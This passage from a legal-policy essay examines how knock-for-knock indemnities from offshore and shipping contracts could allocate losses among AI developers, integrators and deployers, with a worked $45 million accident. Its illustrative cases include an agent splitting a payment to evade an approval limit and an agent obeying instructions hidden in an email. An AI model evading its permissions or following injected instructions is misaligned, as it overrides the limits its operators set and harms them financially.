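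A simplified example shows how liability affects a clinician's decision to consult an AI tool. Suppose she must choose between two treatments, the right choice is worth 100 points, and the tool is right 80% of the time for these patients. If she has no idea which treatment is right, her own judgement is worth 50 points on average and the tool's advice is worth 80, so consulting it gains 30. If she is already 70% sure, it gains only 10. Now suppose liability means she loses 100 points whenever she follows wrong advice. The tool is wrong 20% of the time, so she expects to lose 20 points by following it. She still consults it when she has no idea, but not when she is 70% sure, even though the tool would still help the patient on average.

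The model's first result is that low levels of liability make the doctor use the tool less for the patients the rule was meant to protect.

As liability rises further, the AI firm shifts investment towards the disadvantaged group. Beyond a certain point, it switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes the doctor's legal risk, and her use of the tool for disadvantaged patients recovers. The firm owes no damages itself, but it improves its product because the doctor would otherwise use it less. In the safeguard example, a developer that bore only $20 million of the loss would still buy the safeguard if leaving it out reduced its profit from sales by more than $400,000.

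In the model, a simple rule requiring equal accuracy for both groups can leave both worse off, because the firm may comply mainly by making the tool less accurate for the advantaged group while improving it only modestly for the other. Doctors who are paid for using AI may then use it in cases where it does not help.

The results depend on the model's assumptions, which include one firm and one kind of user and leave out malpractice claims, a larger legal worry for most doctors. The model has no contract between the firm and the doctor, so it can't show what an indemnity from the developer would do. An indemnity that removed the doctor's legal cost would presumably also remove her reason to cut back. The model is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested it against hospitals' behaviour.

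The most important assumption is that the doctor knows how accurate the tool is for each group. The developer improves its product because the doctor can see where it is weak and responds. A deployer that cannot measure a frontier model's flaws will not use it less because of them, so putting the loss on that deployer gives the developer much less reason to fix them.

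## Writing such clauses for a frontier model supply chain

No published proposal appears to apply knock-for-knock indemnities to AI. The closest ideas come from nuclear power. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* would make the developer alone liable for a catastrophe, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers insure one another through a company they own together, as American nuclear operators do. Neither idea would much help a payments company whose AI agent has sent $30 million to the wrong accounts. The offshore, shipping and construction clauses deal with losses of roughly that size, so they are a better starting point.

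### Whose people and property

A knock-for-knock clause for AI would first have to list what belongs to each side. The developer's side would include its staff, affiliates and hosting company, the computers that run its model, and the model's weights. The deployer's side would include its staff, affiliates, equipment, data, money and daily operations. If an agent deleted the deployer's records, the deployer would bear the loss, however badly the developer had trained the agent. If the deployer's runaway agent overloaded the developer's servers, the developer would pay to restore them.

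Weights and data fit this scheme awkwardly because a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched. A developer whose weights leaked through a customer's carelessness would have lost something very valuable without any "damage", so the clause would have to mention copying and disclosure. The developer would probably then demand an exception for leaked weights, and the deployer would want one for its confidential data. The two firms would again be arguing about fault for the losses they fear most. The contract could avoid this by adapting SUPPLYTIME's pollution rule, so that the firm whose systems the copy leaked from would pay, whoever was careless. If the developer's systems only corrupted the deployer's data, the contract could follow the rule for cargo, which leaves the risk with the charterer even while the cargo is on the owner's vessel.

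The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) divide data by owner. The buyer's data includes everything the buyer provides, everything the supplier creates or collects under the contract, and any cleaned or labelled version of either. The supplier indemnifies the buyer against claims that the AI system, or any data other than the buyer's, infringes intellectual property, data protection or similar rights. The buyer gives a matching indemnity for its own data. Both indemnities apply regardless of fault. This is probably the closest any published AI template comes to knock-for-knock, but it doesn't cover injuries, damaged property or lost income.

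The deployer's customers are harder to assign to a group. SUPPLYTIME puts the charterer's clients in the charterer's group, so a developer could argue that a payments company's customers belong in the company's group. The customers could still sue the developer, but the company would have to reimburse it. That is reasonable for business customers that have signed matching terms. Consumers usually haven't agreed to such terms, and putting them in the deployer's group would free the developer from the cost of harming the public, which is the result that critics of knock-for-knock object to most. Treating consumers as outsiders and dividing their claims by fault, as the LOGIC forms do, would leave the developer with part of the cost, but it would require an inquiry into who was at fault.

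The clauses also need to cover the developer's other customers. If one deployer's agent brings down the developer's service, hundreds of other businesses may lose a day's work. Agents belonging to different companies will also deal with one another, often with no contract about who bears the loss if a deal goes wrong. The UK offshore industry's mutual deed is a good precedent. Under a similar deed, each company that signed would bear its own losses from encounters with another signatory's agent, and a developer could make signing a condition of using its service.

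An integrator needs its contract with the developer to match its contract with the deployer. Suppose the developer's contract counts the deployer as part of the integrator's group, but the deployer has promised the integrator nothing. If the deployer sues the developer, the integrator must reimburse the developer and cannot recover the money from the deployer. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) lists liability and dependence on other suppliers among the issues that integrators' customers now have to negotiate, so an integrator cannot assume that the terms will match.

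### Instructions to an agent

Under a time charter, the charterer pays for the consequences of its commercial orders, while the owner remains responsible for navigation. The same division works for some agent failures. If the payments company tells its agent to pay every invoice under $10,000 without checking, and fraudsters send thousands of small invoices, the loss results from the company's order. If the company requires approval above $10,000 and the agent splits a large payment into small ones to avoid the limit, the fault is more like bad navigation. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the supplier largely controls whether an agent stays within the customer's permissions, yet many contracts make the customer bear the consequences if the agent breaks the law.

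A clause could copy the fixed shares that shipping insurers use for cargo claims:

- If the agent did what its instructions and permissions called for, the deployer pays.
- If the agent broke an explicit instruction or went beyond its permissions, the developer pays.
- In every other case, including those where the records are unclear, each pays half.

Most disputes would concern vague instructions such as "cut our costs". This clause would usually split the resulting losses equally, so deployers would gain by setting precise limits, and developers by training their agents to ask before doing something drastic.

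The equal split also suits a common attack in which an agent obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, because neither firm gave those instructions. The developer would argue that the deployer chose to let the agent read outside email, much as a charterer chooses a port, and should bear the ordinary risks of that choice. That is fair for a well-known trick that a simple filter would stop. The shipping rule is less helpful for a new kind of attack. It makes the shipowner bear abnormal events because the shipowner insures the ship, and neither the developer nor the deployer is clearly in that position.

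IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology agency, has asked who should bear the loss if every firm took the relevant safeguards and an agent still behaved unpredictably. One factor it suggests is whether the division of risk reflects the division of benefits. On that view, half of the loss may be too much for a developer that earns $500,000 a year from a customer that saves millions. The parties could agree on a different split, as long as they do so before an accident.

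This does not apply if the supplier gives the instructions itself. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) distinguishes vendors that sell access to an AI tool from those that use AI to write software or reports for a customer. The second kind of vendor chooses the tool and gives the instructions, so it has little reason to pass the loss back to the customer.

### Hazards the developer did not disclose

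The dangerous cargo rule fits a developer that supplies a flawed model, because the deployer cannot inspect the model, just as a carrier cannot inspect sealed containers. The developer would pay for harm from a hazard it had not disclosed, while a deployer that knew about the hazard and deployed the model anyway would bear the loss.

English law makes a shipper liable even for dangers in its cargo that it could not have known about. An AI clause that covered only the flaws a developer knew of would reward the developer for testing less. A clause as strict as the shipping rule would give the developer a reason to look for flaws, but it would also make the developer liable for nearly every surprising error, so few would sign it without a cap on liability.

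Either version fails if the developer can escape liability by warning that a model "may make mistakes". Companies already write warnings like that. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents with the risk warnings in companies' filings to the US securities regulator. For 94 incidents of a kind that the company had warned about, the AI model used as the main coder judged that 43 of the warnings described the harm only in general terms or for a different system. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the documents accompanying published models also often warn of harmful content without describing the failures or the conditions that produce them. The clause should therefore count a hazard as disclosed only if the developer has described the kind of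 task, the conditions and the measured failure rate.

Flaws also come to light after the sale. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association, suggests in the drafting notes to its *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) that customers consider asking the supplier to report defects and safety issues that other users have found. A rule like NEC4's on early warnings could help enforce that duty. Under such a rule, a developer that learned of a flaw in March but told the deployer in June would pay for the harm the flaw caused in between.

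### New versions and fine-tuned models

In construction, the employer orders a change and pays for it. AI developers change their models on their own initiative, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that they can do so without telling deployers. SCL's sample wording for suppliers lets them update the system at any time without notice. Its wording for customers forbids updates that make the system perform worse, and requires the supplier to keep earlier versions, log the differences between them and restore an earlier one on request.

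A new fuel raises a similar problem for a shipowner, whose engines have to burn whatever the charterer buys. A clause that BIMCO adopted in 2026 lets charterers supply biofuel that meets listed technical standards, and covers how to verify the fuel's quality and adjust the ship's promised speed and fuel consumption (BIMCO, 2026). A clause for AI models could similarly require a new version to pass agreed tests on the deployer's own tasks. The developer would pay for mistakes caused by any untested version it imposed. If the deployer kept using an old version after a fair trial period, it would bear any loss the new one would have prevented.

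Keeping the old version also helps the firms show how many mistakes an update added. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices a month, and its mistakes rise from 100 to 300 after an update. If the firms run the same invoices through both versions and get the same counts, they can attribute 200 of the 300 mistakes to the update. At $1,000 a mistake, the developer owes $200,000. A single unusual accident is harder to attribute, because a model may act differently each time and the firms would have to recreate the agent's environment and repeat the task many times.

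The same comparison could settle many disputes over fine-tuning, in which an integrator or deployer trains a model further for its own purposes. The developer bears the loss if the original model makes the same mistake, and the firm that changed the model bears it otherwise. The test is inexpensive, but it puts some losses on firms that could not have prevented them. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain that a firm modifying a model may know too little about the model to spot the risks it has created, while the original developer cannot predict every modification. They cite research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety features even if nobody intends it.

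A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service is better able to limit the damage because it decides what customers can change and can test the result, so it should arguably share such losses. Integrators should also check how far their existing protection extends. In the podcast *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, two Paul, Weiss lawyers warn that a company's indemnity may cover only one layer of a fine-tuned model.

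### A $45 million accident

Suppose the payments company's agent makes a series of wrong transfers before anyone stops it. The company loses $30 million. Its customers claim another $10 million, and a regulator fines it $3 million. The developer spends $2 million repairing its own systems after the agent disabled them by sending too many requests. The company pays the developer $500,000 a year, and a court would find the developer 70% at fault.

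| Rule | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, with no cap | $29.4 million | $15.6 million |
| Fault, with the developer's liability capped at a year's fees | About $2.5 million | About $42.5 million |
| Equal split of everything except the fine | $21 million | $24 million |
| Knock-for-knock, with customers in the deployer's group | $2 million | $43 million |
| Knock-for-knock, with customers' claims divided by fault | $9 million | $36 million |
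| Knock-for-knock, with customers' claims split equally | $7 million | $38 million |

The fine stays with the deployer throughout, because courts may refuse to let a firm pass on a penalty. Under the uncapped fault rule, the developer bears 70% of the remaining $42 million, and the deployer bears the other 30% plus the fine. Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's AI Act, divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in some discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

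With a cap, the developer pays the deployer only $500,000 of the $28 million it would otherwise owe, and also bears its own $2 million loss. These figures are approximate because the developer might recover up to $600,000 from the deployer for the deployer's share of the fault.

The cap and the first knock-for-knock rule differ by only about $500,000. Present terms already work like a one-sided knock-for-knock. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* describes the usual software arrangement, in which the vendor's liability is capped and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. Customers also indemnify the vendor against other people's claims. But the developer typically keeps the right to sue the customer, and does not promise to protect the customer from claims by the developer's staff, contractors or other users. A balanced clause would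 have the developer give up that right and make that promise. These changes would cost the developer little, and they would not help the payments company much with its $43 million.

The rules differ more in how much the firms would spend arguing over fault. With no cap, each percentage point of fault shifts $420,000 between them. Cutting its share from 70% to 50% would save the developer $8.4 million, so it would spend heavily on lawyers and technical experts. With the cap, the deployer has to prove only that the developer was 1.25% at fault, and it gains nothing by proving more. If the firms divide only the customers' claims by fault, each percentage point shifts $100,000. A carve-out for gross negligence would give the firms reason to spend heavily again, since a single such finding against the developer could raise its share from $2 million to $29.4 million.

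Suppose the developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that would, on average, prevent one such accident among all its customers. Under the first knock-for-knock rule, the safeguard would save the developer only $2 million, so the developer would not buy it. If the developer bore part of the customers' claims, the safeguard would save it $7 million or $9 million and be worth buying. A fairly small share of the loss can be enough because the developer pays for the safeguard once and it protects every customer. Some of the research that *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reviews finds that developers tend to be the firms that can avoid harm most cheaply. If that is right, a clause that makes the developer bear only its own $2 million loss is hard to defend.

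Splitting customers' claims equally, with each side otherwise bearing its own losses, looks like the best compromise among these rules. It leaves the developer with a stake in the public's safety and avoids a trial over percentages of fault. A deployer that suffers a $30 million loss of its own may still object, because it would have to bear all of it.

### How AI differs from offshore work

Offshore, knock-for-knock protects a contractor with a $10 million job from claims by a customer with a $200 million platform, but in the payments example it protects a large developer from claims by a customer that paid it $500,000. The usual defence of the clause, that a supplier could not otherwise survive an accident, is weak when the developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and one customer has lost $30 million. The defence is stronger if one flaw affects many customers. If 100 deployers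 had the same accident, the developer would owe them about $2.8 billion under the uncapped fault rule.

Integrators are much closer to offshore contractors, since they are often small firms doing moderately priced work on somebody else's valuable operations. Fenwick's *Indemnifying AI Output* tells AI start-ups to expect requests for indemnities over their products' output, and warns that caps may be low compared with the real exposure and that insurance may exclude AI risks. A small integrator might be able to afford a job only if each side promises to bear its own losses.

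Bargaining power may also shift towards customers. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) describes contracts for AI agents moving from ordinary software terms towards outsourcing terms, with broader indemnities, promises about results and rights to audit the supplier. Large customers that win such terms would have no reason to accept plain knock-for-knock.

The kind of loss also differs. An offshore operator can have its platform valued and insure it for that sum, while much of the harm from an AI agent is likely to be financial, such as misdirected payments, lost sales and days of interrupted work. Offshore forms make each party bear its own lost income. That rule transfers to AI contracts, but it would govern most of the loss there, rather than playing a supporting role as it does offshore. A deployer knows better than the developer how much a failure would cost its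 business, which is a reason for the deployer to bear the loss, though a weaker one if it can't buy first-party insurance to match.

When an agent fails, there is also no wreckage to examine, so the evidence is limited to whatever records somebody kept. If the supplier fails to record the agreed information or hand it over, the sample clause in SCL's customer version presumes that the missing records would have proved the disputed point against the supplier, although the customer must still prove causation and loss. SCL's supplier version lets the supplier decide whether to record anything. The European Commission's clauses require automatic logs for as long as the contract lasts, with live access for the buyer as an option.

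Poor evidence supports using knock-for-knock clauses, because they allocate losses without regard to cause, but it also makes accidents harder to learn from. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that proposals for AI insurance and compensation funds put less weight on detailed findings of fault where cause is hard to establish. It argues that insurance alone may make parties less careful unless liability depends on checks such as whether an agent stayed within its limits.

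#### How often another firm's model is involved

A standard form for a supply chain would ideally be based on data about where failures begin, but the largest recent study of AI incidents does not include such data. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and could match 1,901 of them with company filings made before and after the incident. They recorded which companies provided or deployed each system, but not which component had failed.

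The study's nearest figure for the share of accidents caused by another firm's model comes from a side check that also counted companies that had supplied a component, such as a general-purpose model inside another firm's product. This added 53 incidents, for a total of 1,954. The added incidents are under 3% of that total, but the true share could be much higher. They leave out incidents already in the sample that also involved an outside component. The study also covers only companies that file with the American securities regulator, which excludes OpenAI, a company the databases link to more incidents than any in the study except Alphabet.

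Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, so most of the record comes from journalists. The shipping clubs had handled cargo claims for generations before they settled on fixed shares, but anyone who fixed shares for AI today would be guessing. An AI form could help build a better record by requiring both parties to report accidents, and the component involved, to a shared register.

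The study gives some reason to doubt that deployers always understand their own exposure best. Companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had provided the system, but in only 24% where they had just deployed it. The gap does not prove that deployers were less aware of the risk, since they may have covered AI under general warnings about defective products.

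#### Models that come without a fee

A company can download an open-weight model without paying or negotiating with its developer. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, and only 21.2% had a policy restricting their use. A typical permissive licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, which leaves little legal room for a separate policy forbidding certain uses.

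A liability cap based on fees would be zero for a free model. The developer also has no protection, because the firms that download its model have not promised to cover claims against the developer. A mutual deed might help because it needs no payment, and the download site could collect the signatures. But anyone can copy the model to another site, and the users most likely to cause harm are the least likely to sign.

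For most open models, the firm that builds on the model will bear the loss unless the law gives the victim a claim against the developer. A hospital that buys a product built on a free model should ask the integrator for the promises it would otherwise want from the developer, including those about undisclosed hazards and new versions.

### The templates that already exist

Publishers have produced several AI templates, but none is a complete contract that settles who pays for an accident. The European Commission's page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are strong on prevention, allowing the buyer to audit the supplier once a year and after any major change to the system, publish the results and set a deadline for repairs. But apart from indemnities over data and intellectual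 property, they leave liability to the rest of the contract. Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* confirms that the earlier version contained no conditions on liability, payment or the governing law. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, by the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, calls the March 2025 update "really minor" and finds its commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract.

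SCL's 2023 clauses cover more of the relationship. They set wording for suppliers beside wording for customers, with notes on each, and SCL published a supplement, *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024). The eight contributors to the 2023 clauses came from law firms, a barristers' chambers and companies, including JP Morgan Chase and the self-driving car developer Wayve. Seeing both positions helps a negotiator, but BIMCO's forms save time because BIMCO has chosen one position. Lutz, Rubin and colleagues (2024) worked with an American Bar Association task force on *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, which takes the buyer's side.

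Common Paper, an American publisher of free standard contracts, includes default indemnities in its agreement for cloud software. A committee chose these defaults, which include the provider's promise to cover lawsuits over intellectual property, according to Common Paper's *Indemnity Clauses in Contracts*. Bonterms publishes similar cloud terms. Forms like these show that software companies will adopt a neutral text, but the forms were written for ordinary software, which does not move money or give medical advice unprompted.

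Older standard forms such as SUPPLYTIME often recorded what firms were already doing, but drafters of AI contracts have less existing practice to record. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI were rare. Public filings may not represent private deals, but lawyers at Paul, Weiss also see no market standard for indemnities over AI output.

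### Who could play BIMCO's part

BIMCO's example suggests that a publisher of standard clauses needs members on both sides of the deal and a committee that acts quickly but still rejects weak drafts. Marine Link's *New BIMCO Clause Addresses USTR Actions* (2025) reports that a BIMCO subcommittee began work on a clause about new American port fees in June 2025, and that the main committee had adopted it by 22 July. The biofuel clause took longer because the committee sent a draft back for more work in February 2026, BIMCO reported. Clauses for frontier models would also need to be written quickly, since a clause about chatbots would be a poor fit for agents released a year later. BIMCO is unlikely to write them. Its *AI-generated contracts and clauses* (2026) concerns shipping firms that use AI to draft their own contracts.

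No current publisher is fully equipped to write these clauses. The Commission mainly represents public buyers, and its clauses carry a notice that they are not its official position. SCL has the legal expertise but does not represent the AI industry or its customers. A trade body such as techUK could bring suppliers together, but it would need to involve buyers and insurers before anyone trusted the result.

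Frontier developers have the least reason to take part, because their own terms already leave customers with most of the loss. Shipowners accepted a balanced SUPPLYTIME in return for protection from much larger claims. A balanced AI form could offer developers a more modest benefit, such as a clear position when a customer cannot pay its indemnity. Pressure would probably have to come from legislators, from governments as buyers, or from insurers that offered cover only to firms using an agreed form. The shipping clubs have that power because shipowners cannot easily do without them, but AI insurers do not have it yet.

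Integrators may be a more promising place to begin. Their contracts with developers and deployers often do not match, they are numerous enough to form an association, and they can't absorb a $45 million accident. Contractors in that position were among the firms that helped design the UK offshore industry's mutual deed. A form between integrators and deployers would not need a frontier developer's signature. It could set terms on instructions, records, new versions and customers' claims for a large part of the market, though it could not make the developer pay for a flaw in the model.
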